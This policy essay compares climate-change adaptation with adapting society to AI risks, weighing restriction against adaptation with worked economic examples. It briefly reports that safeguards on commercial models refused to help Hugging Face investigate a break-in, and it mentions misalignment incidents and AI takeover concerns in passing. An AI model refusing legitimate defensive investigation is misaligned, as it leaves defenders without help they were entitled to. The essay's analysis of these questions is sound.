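In the 1980s, people working on climate policy considered adaptation an important option. But for much of the next two decades, many campaigners for emission cuts wanted little to do with it, as Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) recount in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*. In 1992, Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness". He also worried that talk of it would be a "soothing message of reassurance", according to The New Republic's *The Adaptation Generation*. Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, explains in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation* that people thought adapting meant giving up on mitigation.

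Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons to lift the taboo. Emission cuts take many decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, so some warming was unavoidable. Societies were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as rapid population growth along coasts. Finally, the countries likely to suffer most were asking for help with adaptation, as in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

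The second reason has the most radical consequences. In the Philippines, policy-makers had begun to plan for a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year, but people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. Over a decade, a sea-level rise of 3 millimetres a year adds up to 3 centimetres, while land that sinks 5 centimetres a year drops by half a metre. Limiting the pumping would therefore do far more to prevent floods than any emission cut.

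Pielke and colleagues blamed this oversight partly on the UN climate convention, which treats adaptation only as a response to human-caused climate change. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining “climate change”*, had already argued that the convention's narrow definition of climate change creates a bias against adaptation. Under that definition, a country could ask for help with the extra flooding that emissions cause, but not with the much larger amount of flooding it would have had anyway.

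Gore later changed his mind. He told The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", a remark Pielke quotes in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. Governments also agreed in the 2015 Paris Agreement that climate finance should aim for a balance between mitigation and adaptation. In Glasgow in 2021, rich countries promised to double their adaptation funding for developing countries from its 2019 level by 2025, and the 2025 conference in Brazil called for tripling it by 2035.

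This history can't show whether Gore's original fear was justified, because too many other things affected climate policy over the same years.

### Does hearing about adaptation weaken support for cutting emissions?

Researchers have run experiments to test the fear that learning about adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions. The risk compensation hypothesis predicts this effect, because people who hear about ways to cope with warming will worry less. The risk salience hypothesis predicts that they will worry more and support larger cuts, because reading about flood defences, for example, also reminds people of floods.

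In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) had people read a news article about an irrigation technology. One version presented it as a way to cope with drought, another as a way to cut emissions, and a third simply as more efficient. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the others, and were keener to subsidise the technology. This effect may well be chance, since it appeared in only one political group and a second experiment didn't replicate it, but neither experiment gave any sign that talk of adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

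Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, went further by checking what people did as well as what they said. They recruited 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers and showed some of them one of two short videos about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop. One video stressed that cover crops help a farm withstand climate change, and the other that they help limit it. A control group saw no video.

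Farmers who saw the adaptation video were more supportive of a national agreement to cut farming emissions than the control group, while the mitigation video had no significant effect on support. Neither video changed how many farmers applied for the government's cover-crop subsidy later that year. Only 369 of the 513 farmers gave complete answers on the policy, so the result on support is less certain than the full sample size suggests.

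Byfuglien and colleagues also review earlier work. Evans and colleagues found in 2014 that people who had just answered questions about sea-level rise and local adaptation were more willing to reduce their own emissions. Urban and colleagues ran five experiments in four countries, and in two of them, focusing on adaptation first improved people's attitudes to mitigation. In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) tested 2,000 Americans to see whether information about the costs of adapting affects support for mitigation. Byfuglien and colleagues count this study among those that support risk salience.

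The largest test concerned geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. This is arguably a harder test, because a technical fix sounds more like an excuse to keep polluting than a sea wall does. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* reports an experiment on about 340,000 Facebook users that measured whether messages about geoengineering changed their support for a large environmental charity. The messages mostly had no effect in either direction, except when the messenger or framing was extreme.

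These results are fairly good evidence that a short message about adaptation doesn't put ordinary people off mitigation, and weaker evidence that it makes them keener on it. They don't cover the people Gore had most reason to worry about, such as a minister with one budget for both or a company looking for an argument against regulation. An AI developer deciding how much risk to take is also in a different position from a farmer watching a video.

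### What adaptation costs

Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. The OECD's figures cover money that rich countries provide or raise for poorer ones, so they exclude what rich countries spend on adaptation at home, such as building sea walls. The share shows that adaptation is no longer taboo, at least among donors, but it doesn't measure how much money adaptation needs.

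The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates this each year in its Adaptation Gap Report. The figures below for developing countries come from the November 2026 edition, as reported in Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026) and Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026).

| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Estimated need by 2035, before inflation | 305 |
| The same need after inflation | 420 |
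| International public funding in 2024 | 28.2 to 31.7 |
| International public funding in 2035, if it triples as planned | 85 to 120 |
| The same, plus the countries' own public spending | 154 to 189 |

So even if rich countries keep their latest promise and poor countries spend what UNEP expects, they will together cover less than half the need. The estimate also leaves out most of what private companies will have to spend, which could add $260 billion a year.

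Such estimates depend on the method. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* put the need at $310 billion using models and $365 billion using countries' own plans. There is less basis for an estimate for AI. Bernardi and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and companies for "sufficient funds" but don't estimate the amount, and anyone estimating it would first have to decide which threats to include.

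Funding labels can also be misleading. The 2026 report examined 111 investments by 13 climate funds and facilities, and found that only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale. Resilience was a secondary benefit in 75, and 21 had no direct adaptation focus. Budgets for "AI resilience" need the same scrutiny because they already mix adaptation with work on the models.

### Limits, losses and adaptation that backfires

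Adaptation can't prevent every loss, however much money it gets. The IPCC wrote in 2007 that the size and speed of climate change impose some of the limits. Climate researchers now distinguish hard limits, where nothing people can do will prevent the harm, from soft limits, where a solution may exist but the people who need it can't get it. Tropical coral reefs face a hard limit because hotter seas kill the coral and people can't cool the ocean. A farmer faces a soft limit if irrigation would save the crops from drought but the farmer can't afford a pump.

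Residual loss is the harm that remains after people have adapted. In 2014 the villagers of Vunidogoloa in Fiji moved inland to escape flooding and erosion. The move made them safer, but they still lost the place by the sea where their families had lived. Money can cover only part of a loss like that, and little is available. According to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026), 119 developing countries requested $2.8 billion from an international loss and damage fund in its first round, but the fund had only $342 million to give, about 12% of the total requested.

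Maladaptation is adaptation that ends up increasing the risk. After a hurricane flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US government began building higher levees. The levees kept out smaller floods, but they also encouraged people to live on the low-lying land behind them, where developers put up many new homes. When the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many of those homes flooded.

All four ideas are useful for AI. A pathogen with no treatment would be a hard limit for medicine. A water company that can't afford new controllers is at a soft limit, which a grant could remove. Patients whose records a hacker has published suffer a residual loss even if the hospital restores every file. It would be maladaptation if a hospital gave an AI security system administrator access to all its computers, and the system stopped dozens of small attacks but then let an attacker who took control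 of it into every computer. Until then, a yearly count of blocked attacks would make the system look successful.

### How far does the parallel hold?

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, while a sea wall mostly protects the town that builds it. Towns should therefore need less persuading to adapt than countries need to cut emissions. Pielke and colleagues doubted that the difference is so sharp. They pointed out that cities, states and companies were already cutting emissions on their own, and thought that adaptation was neglected at every level partly because no prominent international body drew attention to its broad benefits.

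The division is even less clear for AI. A hospital's generator protects people locally, as a sea wall does, but a patch for PHP protects websites everywhere, including those whose owners pay nothing towards it. Some adaptation to AI therefore needs shared funding, just as emission cuts need shared effort.

Restriction fits the parallel less well, because cuts in emissions add up, while a single release can make a dangerous model available to everyone. If nine out of ten equal polluters halve their emissions, the total falls by 45 per cent. If nine out of ten developers withhold a dangerous model and the tenth publishes an equivalent one, the other nine have only delayed public access to it. That delay can be very valuable, but welcoming partial participation, as climate negotiators do, could be a serious mistake in AI policy.

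AI also differs from climate in timing. Pielke and colleagues' first argument for adaptation was that the climate responds slowly to emissions cuts. That argument doesn't carry over to AI, because withholding a model works immediately. The case for adapting to AI has to rest instead on the flaws of restrictions, which can leak, fail or block too much good use. Once someone has published a model, though, it resembles carbon dioxide already in the air. It may be even harder to remove, since forests absorb some carbon dioxide but nobody can recall every copy of a model.

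Societies also have much less time to adapt to AI than to climate change. At 3 millimetres a year, the sea takes about 33 years to rise 10 centimetres, so engineers can build a wall, watch how it performs and raise it later. In cybersecurity, open models have recently been about half a year behind frontier models. A national plan that officials revise every five years might work for sea-level rise, but several generations of AI models would come out between revisions.

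Nor does the sea have a plan. A storm doesn't avoid the town with the new wall and look for one without, as a scammer might, so estimates of how much a climate measure will save needn't allow for an opponent's response. (Sea walls can worsen erosion further along the coast, so even here the contrast isn't perfect.)

Governments can also set climate targets and measure progress toward them in tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a tonne causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. AI capability has no comparable unit, and one model can outperform another on some benchmarks and do worse on others. AI's part in a particular harm is also often hard to trace.

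However, climate damage is harder to attribute than climate change. Pielke and colleagues cite an estimate that the population at risk from malaria would double by 2080 even without climate change, and that climate change would increase the risk by at most 7 per cent. Concentrating on the increase due to climate change would therefore be a poor way to protect people from malaria.

This is probably the most useful lesson for AI, and it raises a problem for the definition used by Bernardi and colleagues. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, which resembles the climate convention's narrow definition. Suppose a fund for AI adaptation pays a hospital only to reduce the extra risk that AI creates. The hospital might buy a detector for AI-written malware and leave its ten-year-old software unpatched, even though that software lets in both human and AI attackers. Attackers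 using AI in 2026 mostly exploited old weaknesses, so a fund that repairs these weaknesses, regardless of who might exploit them, is likely to do more good. The narrow definition is still useful for comparing policies, but it would be a poor rule for deciding who gets a grant.

Another argument from climate policy applies to AI almost unchanged. *Adaptation to Global Warming (2010)* argues that nobody can yet predict regional climate changes well enough to know which adaptations people will need, or whether these will be cheaper than cutting emissions. It concludes that societies should both control emissions and prepare to adapt. Forecasts of which AI capability will spread next, and what people will do with it, are surely no more reliable.

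The last difference makes adaptation easier for AI than for climate change, because AI systems can help with it. One system can find the flaws that another would exploit, whereas carbon dioxide doesn't help anyone build a sea wall, though the cheap energy that produced it may have. But this also means that restricting AI can get in the way of adapting to it. The safeguards on commercial models stopped Hugging Face from using them to investigate a break-in, while closing a coal-fired power station rarely stops a town from building a sea wall. Economists' models of whether mitigation and adaptation complement or replace each other would need to change to account for this.

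### Climate writers on AI

In November 2026 the magazine Breakthrough Journal published an essay on AI by two long-standing critics of apocalyptic environmentalism. They claim no expertise in AI, but say that their careers in environmental risk have taught them to ask exactly how a catastrophe would happen. They argue that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that the measures that help are more readily available and less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose. They want less discussion of extinction and more of what people might do with AI as a tool.

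This fits the malaria example well and supports spending on ordinary defences. They are also right that extinction is a poor threshold for concern, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. Their dismissal of misalignment is less convincing. They say that high-profile incidents have involved models in training or testing, where developers deliberately push them to their limits. But Hugging Face was a real company with real credentials to steal, and experience with familiar risks can't settle whether a new risk will continue to resemble them.

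In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, the climate journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) also compares AI with climate change, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She objects to people who call climate change or an AI takeover inevitable when different choices could avoid it, and notes that they often have an interest in making it come true. Bernardi and colleagues hold capabilities fixed only to compare outcomes, so her objection doesn't quite apply to them. It is still a fair warning about how others may use their idea, because "we have to adapt" can easily come to mean that nobody could have prevented the problem.

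Her best example is the plan to let warming pass 1.5°C and bring temperatures down later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. She points out that the technology has never worked at close to the necessary scale. A government that let a dangerous AI capability spread because it expected defensive AI to catch up would be taking a similar risk.

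## Does adaptation complement restriction or replace it?

A government that lets a dangerous AI capability spread because it trusts its defences is using adaptation in place of restriction. Bernardi and colleagues don't want that, and call adaptation a "crucial complement" to measures that modify capabilities. Economists have long asked whether adaptation to climate change complements emissions cuts or replaces them, and many would hesitate to call adaptation a complement.

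### Two meanings of "complement"

In economics, two measures are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. A smoke alarm and a fire extinguisher are complements, because an early warning gives people time to use the extinguisher. Two smoke alarms in the same room are substitutes, because each makes the other less necessary.

Many people use "complementary" more loosely than economists, who call mitigation and adaptation complements only if society should adapt more when cutting emissions becomes cheaper. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, accept that it is usually best to use both against climate change, and that a greater threat calls for more of both. But in their models, society generally should not adapt more when emission cuts become cheaper, which makes sense if extra cuts leave less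 damage for adaptation to prevent.

The same gap between the two meanings appears in an earlier example, where a capability would cause 100 units of harm. Restriction alone reduced the harm to 40, adaptation alone to 70, and the two together to 28. Let $V$ be the harm that restriction $R$ and adaptation $A$ prevent. They are complements if

$$V(R \text{ and } A) > V(R) + V(A).$$

Here the left side is 72 and the right side is 60 + 30 = 90, so adaptation and restriction are substitutes, even though using both prevents the most harm. Calling adaptation a "crucial complement" is therefore fairly safe in the loose sense but doubtful in the strict sense.

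### Lowering the odds or limiting the damage

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Moving a can of petrol away from the stove is self-protection against fire, and fitting a sprinkler is self-insurance. They found that insurance bought from a company is a substitute for self-insurance but can complement self-protection, as summarised in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001).

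Insurance can encourage customers to take care if the insurer can see what they are doing. If it can't, insurance makes carelessness cheaper. An insurer that can see that a customer has removed stored petrol may cut the premium, and a lower bill every year can be a better reason to take care than the remote prospect of a fire.

The IPCC's *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them* describes climate mitigation as lowering the odds of a damaging event and adaptation as reducing its consequences, so mitigation is worth less if more people can adapt. Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, use the theory of endogenous risk, in which risk depends partly on what people do about it. They warn that governments can undermine their own policies by planning mitigation and adaptation as if neither affected the other.

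The IPCC's version doesn't apply neatly to AI, because adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense includes measures that prevent harm as well as measures that limit it. Avoidance and defence mostly make harm less likely, as restriction does, while remedy reduces the damage. Classifying a measure as adaptation therefore doesn't show how it will interact with a restriction, which depends on how the harm comes about.

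### When losses multiply

Suppose a capability would cause losses of 100, and adaptation halves whatever losses occur. Used alone, it saves 50. If a restriction has already cut the losses to 20, the same adaptation saves only 10. In general, if restriction removes a share $r$ of the loss $L$, and adaptation removes a share $a$ of what remains, then adaptation saves

$$a(1 - r)L,$$

which shrinks as $r$ grows. Restriction loses value in the same way, saving 80 without adaptation and 40 with it.

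If the adaptation costs 30, it is worth buying when there is no restriction but not when there is one that works. If the restriction fails with probability $f$, adaptation saves $10(1-f) + 50f$ on average, which reaches 30 only when $f$ is one half. To justify an expensive defence against a harm that a restriction mostly prevents, one therefore has to estimate how often models leak, not just show that they sometimes do.

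This is probably the usual relationship for harms that people can add up and recover from, such as money lost to scams, but two things can reverse it.

Restriction and adaptation can complement each other when harm has to stay below a threshold. Imagine an attack with an AI-designed toxin that would send 100 people to a hospital with 25 intensive-care beds. A restriction that leaves the attacker with a weaker toxin reduces the number of patients to 40, a stock of antidotes reduces it to 50, and the two together reduce it to 20. Only the combination keeps the hospital from being overwhelmed. *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools for reducing the risk* (Yohe and Strzepek, 2007) reports a similar finding for flooding along the Brahmaputra and Ganges. Mitigation makes adaptation better at keeping conditions within a tolerable limit where climate change has smooth and manageable effects,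 but it may make adaptation less productive for a while where the effects vary over time.

Restriction can also change the cost of adapting. Ingham and colleagues found that mitigation and adaptation can be complements in a special case, where the cost of adapting depends on the amount of mitigation. This case may be less unusual for AI. A water company, for example, pays less to replace its controllers during normal maintenance than in an emergency. Suppose a mild restriction cuts losses from 100 to 80, so that adaptation saves 40 instead of 50. If the restriction also slows the spread of the capability enough to lower the cost of adapting from 30 to 15, the net benefit of adapting rises from 20 to 25. But a restriction can also raise the cost of adapting, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

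### Delay before a disaster nobody can undo

The best case for calling adaptation and restriction complements involves time and an irreversible harm. Suppose that once a capability has spread, there is a 5 per cent chance each month of an attack that causes a disaster nobody can undo. A government looking 24 months ahead can harden society against the attack, which ends the risk from month 12. It can also delay the spread from month 5 to month 12.

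If the capability spreads in month 5 and nobody hardens anything, society faces 19 months of risk, and its chance of escape is $0.95^{19}$, or 38 per cent. The other combinations work the same way:

| | No hardening | Hardening complete at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability spreads in month 5 | 38% | 70% |
| Capability spreads in month 12 | 54% | 100% |
| Gain from the delay | 16 points | 30 points |

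The delay is worth nearly twice as much with the hardening as without it.

This happens because the delay removes exactly seven months of risk in both columns, which multiplies the chance of escape by about 1.43 in each. That adds more to 70 per cent than to 38. Surviving month 8 is worth more to a society that will also survive month 20. The result depends on the disaster being final. If the harm were scams costing $5 million a month, the delay would save $35 million with or without the hardening, and the measures would be neither complements nor substitutes.

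The example is optimistic, since few programmes finish on time and hardly any remove a risk completely. It also assumes that work starts at once. If the government instead begins a 12-month programme only when the capability has spread, society faces 12 months of risk whether that happens in month 5 or month 12. Its chance of escaping harm is 54 per cent in both cases, so the delay brings no benefit beyond postponing the work.

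### The dispute over nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should restrict access to dangerous AI, keeping it from terrorists and small pariah states much as they do with nuclear material. States would track advanced chips, protect the weights of powerful models from theft, and get companies to build in safeguards against malicious use.

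Under the rule proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, states should let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, whether to limit it is debatable. They put biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure in the catastrophic group. A pathogen copies itself, while cures take a long time to develop. Infrastructure owners may leave software unpatched for years or decades because the system has to run without interruption, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version.

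This argument treats adaptation as a substitute for restriction, and it is right that restriction keeps almost its full value where adaptation achieves little. But governments can shorten the delay in patching, for example by paying to replace equipment whose maker has disappeared. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that transformers destroyed in an attack can take years to replace, which is a good reason for a power company to keep spares. The balance between attack and defence depends partly on how much society has already adapted, so that balance alone can't settle whether adapting is worthwhile. Their argument is harder to answer for pathogens, because no amount of spending guarantees a cure.

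They also argue that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. The engineers who devised the cyber kill chain argued almost the reverse, that an attacker has to succeed at every step and defenders need to stop only one. Both can be right about the same network. Suppose it has 100 entry points with five steps behind each, and the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance at every step. Each route has only a 3 per cent chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is 96 per cent. If the defenders double the steps to ten, the chance that at least one works falls to 9 per cent. A government can help defenders both by reducing the number of entry points and by adding layers of defence.

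Toner wrote her essay on nonproliferation partly in reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. Her main objection is that any given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, so controls would have to become more invasive even as they became less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for controls on chips by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its performance. That is good evidence that more computing makes better models, but not that a model able to help a novice make smallpox will need as many chips in five years as it does today.

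Toner doesn't reject their tools altogether. She thinks chips that can report their location, for example, might one day help verify agreements between the United States and China. She also criticises supporters of open models who argue that restriction won't work but don't address the danger that remains.

Part of the disagreement may be a misunderstanding. Toner finds that many people who say they favour nonproliferation are, when pressed, at least as worried about an AI takeover as about misuse. They want measures such as delaying open releases by a year or two, stopping China from stealing American models and giving defenders time to prepare, and Toner wants much the same. This is the delay to month 12 in the example with the irreversible disaster, whether it is called nonproliferation or an adaptation buffer.

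Disagreement remains over threats for which no defence will be ready in a year or two. Toner argues that adaptation is a better focus than clamping down on access, but she admits that it may prove so hard that attacks cause huge damage. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is likely and a vaccine is ten years away could accept everything she says about cost and still want to restrict access for as long as the restrictions work.

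Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the 2024 analysis of marginal risk, put resilience first more firmly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because it concentrates AI in a few places whose failure would affect everyone. If they are right, restriction can reduce how much society adapts, as well as the value of adapting. For example, a water company that believes attackers can't get dangerous models has little reason to replace its controllers.

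That effect could be large enough to make a restriction harmful. Suppose a capability would cause harm of 100 if it spread to an unprepared society and 30 if it spread to a prepared one. Suppose also that people prepare fully if there is no restriction and not at all if there is one. Without a restriction, the harm is 30. With one, the expected harm is 100 multiplied by the chance that the restriction fails, so the restriction does more harm than good if that chance is above 30 per cent. But the assumption that people prepare fully without a restriction looks optimistic, because infrastructure owners have left old flaws unpatched for years with no restriction on AI to reassure them.

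### When is a restriction on capabilities warranted?

Anderljung and Hazell take a position between these. They see a stronger case for restriction when other measures fall short, the harm is large, and it would barely hinder good uses.

Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons. States can't easily defend against them, and would rather not depend on threats of retaliation, so they try to limit who has them. Anderljung and Hazell explain American controls on chip exports to China in a similar way, since the United States probably can't intervene later against what it regards as misuse. Under this condition, adaptation is a substitute for restriction, because the case for restriction weakens as adaptation improves.

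Large harms justify spending more on a precise restriction. For drug-discovery software that can also find poisons, Anderljung and Hazell suggest an online service that withholds highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for researchers who need them to develop countermeasures. The approval process keeps the restriction from obstructing the people who are trying to adapt.

The third condition includes cases where a change to the AI system makes later measures work better. Anderljung and Hazell report that a detector from OpenAI recognised 26 per cent of AI-generated text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text. If 1,000 of 10,000 messages came from AI, the detector would flag 260 of them along with 810 that people had written, and a social network could do very little with the result. If developers added a watermark and detection improved to 90 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms,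 the detector would flag 900 AI messages and 90 others, and labelling them would start to make sense. The watermark, a capability-modifying intervention, and the labelling, a form of adaptation, would then be strict complements, at least until people learned to remove the watermark by having another system paraphrase the text.

Anderljung and Hazell also recommend that developers release generative models broadly only once safeguards such as good detection systems exist. That makes adaptation a condition for easing a restriction, which is sensible if somebody checks that the condition has been met.

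### Developers who rely on other people's defences

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. An AI developer, for example, might release a riskier model because banks check payments and hospitals have generators. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation shouldn't free developers to do this, because adaptation can fail just as safeguards can.

If better defences halve the harm from a useful model, publishing it may now do more good than harm, and Bernardi and colleagues count this as one of the benefits of adapting. Releasing a model that would once have been too harmful is therefore not always moral hazard. The problem arises when the developer bears only part of the harm.

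For example, suppose a release would earn a developer $30 million, bring no benefit to anyone else, and cause expected harm of $100 million, of which the developer expects to pay 40 per cent. The developer would lose $10 million, so it holds the model back. Then society adapts and the expected harm falls to $50 million. The developer's share is now $20 million, so it releases the model and makes $10 million. Everyone else suffers $30 million of new harm, on top of what they paid for the adaptation. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would still hold the model back.

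Nobody seems to have shown how often developers reason like this, and the climate experiments on moral hazard didn't test anyone in a developer's position. But developers could plausibly reason this way when they revise their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's researchers, who count "societal readiness" among their measures against misuse, expect developers to make such revisions as society adapts. That is reasonable if the power companies really have installed their patches, but it also means that a company may be judging society's readiness for a product it wants to sell.

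A researcher could look for moral hazard by comparing how far developers relax their thresholds with how much the relevant defences have measurably improved. If screening by DNA companies stops 50% more attempts than before, and developers start releasing models they think are ten times as dangerous, the improved screening can't be the whole reason.

### Who pays and who decides

Restrictions reduce developers' sales and limit users' access, while hospitals, banks, water companies and taxpayers pay for most adaptation. Each side therefore has a reason to recommend the measure that mainly burdens the other. A developer that recommends adaptation may be sincere, but it also benefits from a measure that others would mostly pay for.

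Two ways to make developers bear these costs are liability and a levy on powerful models to fund defences. A levy raises money before the harm occurs. However, it has to be large enough to affect the decision to release, and a government can't easily collect it from a foreign developer that gives its model away. For those models, the public will probably have to pay for adaptation, whether or not that is fair.

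Splitting the decisions between departments causes a different problem. The IPCC criticizes climate policy as fragmented, treating mitigation as a response to climate change and adaptation as a response to natural hazards. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, which extends Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to whole countries, also reports a tendency towards misallocation.

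This could happen with AI. In the example where losses multiply, suppose the technology ministry can impose the restriction, which cuts losses from 100 to 20 at a cost of 60, and the health ministry can pay 30 for the adaptation, which halves losses. Each ministry considers only its own measure and finds a net benefit of 20. If both go ahead, the country spends 90 to reduce its losses by 90, for no net benefit.

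When the measures are complements, the ministries can make the opposite mistake. In the example with the irreversible disaster, a technology ministry that ignores the hardening will think the delay is worth 16 percentage points. If it would accept a delay only for an improvement of at least 20 points, it will reject one that is actually worth 30.

In a staged release, the developer usually also decides when a delay ends. It knows what its model can do, but the water companies are the ones who know how many pumping stations have new controllers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes cooperate on testing frontier models before release, so that states have the time and knowledge to adapt. A government could go further and tie the release to measured progress, such as new controllers at 90 per cent of stations. It would also need to set a final date, so that the slowest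 water companies could not delay a useful model for years. These measures would not bind a developer outside the government's reach.

### When each relation holds

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Both measures reduce the same recoverable losses | A model that refuses to write scams, and a bank that checks payments |
| Independent | The harm accrues at a steady rate, and the measures remove different months of it | Delaying a scam tool by seven months, and blocking it from month 12 |
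| Complements | The harm is irreversible, and people use the delay to prepare | Holding back a model while laboratories develop a vaccine |
| Complements | Neither measure alone keeps the harm within what a service can handle | A weaker toxin, and a stock of antidotes |
| Complements | The restriction makes adapting cheaper or more effective | A watermark, and a platform's labels |
| In conflict | The restriction takes away something defenders need | A filter that blocks the analysis of a real attack |

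The relation between adaptation and restriction can also change while a policy is in force. Suppose the government in the example with the irreversible disaster extends its delay from month 12 to month 18. Without hardening, this raises the chance of escaping the disaster from 54 to 74 per cent. If the hardening finished on time in month 12, the extension adds nothing, because the chance is already 100 per cent, and the government should let people have the model. But if the hardening won't finish until month 18, the extension raises the chance from 74 to 100 per cent. Whether to keep the restriction therefore depends on how far the hardening has got, which the government can't know if it fixes the end date at the start.
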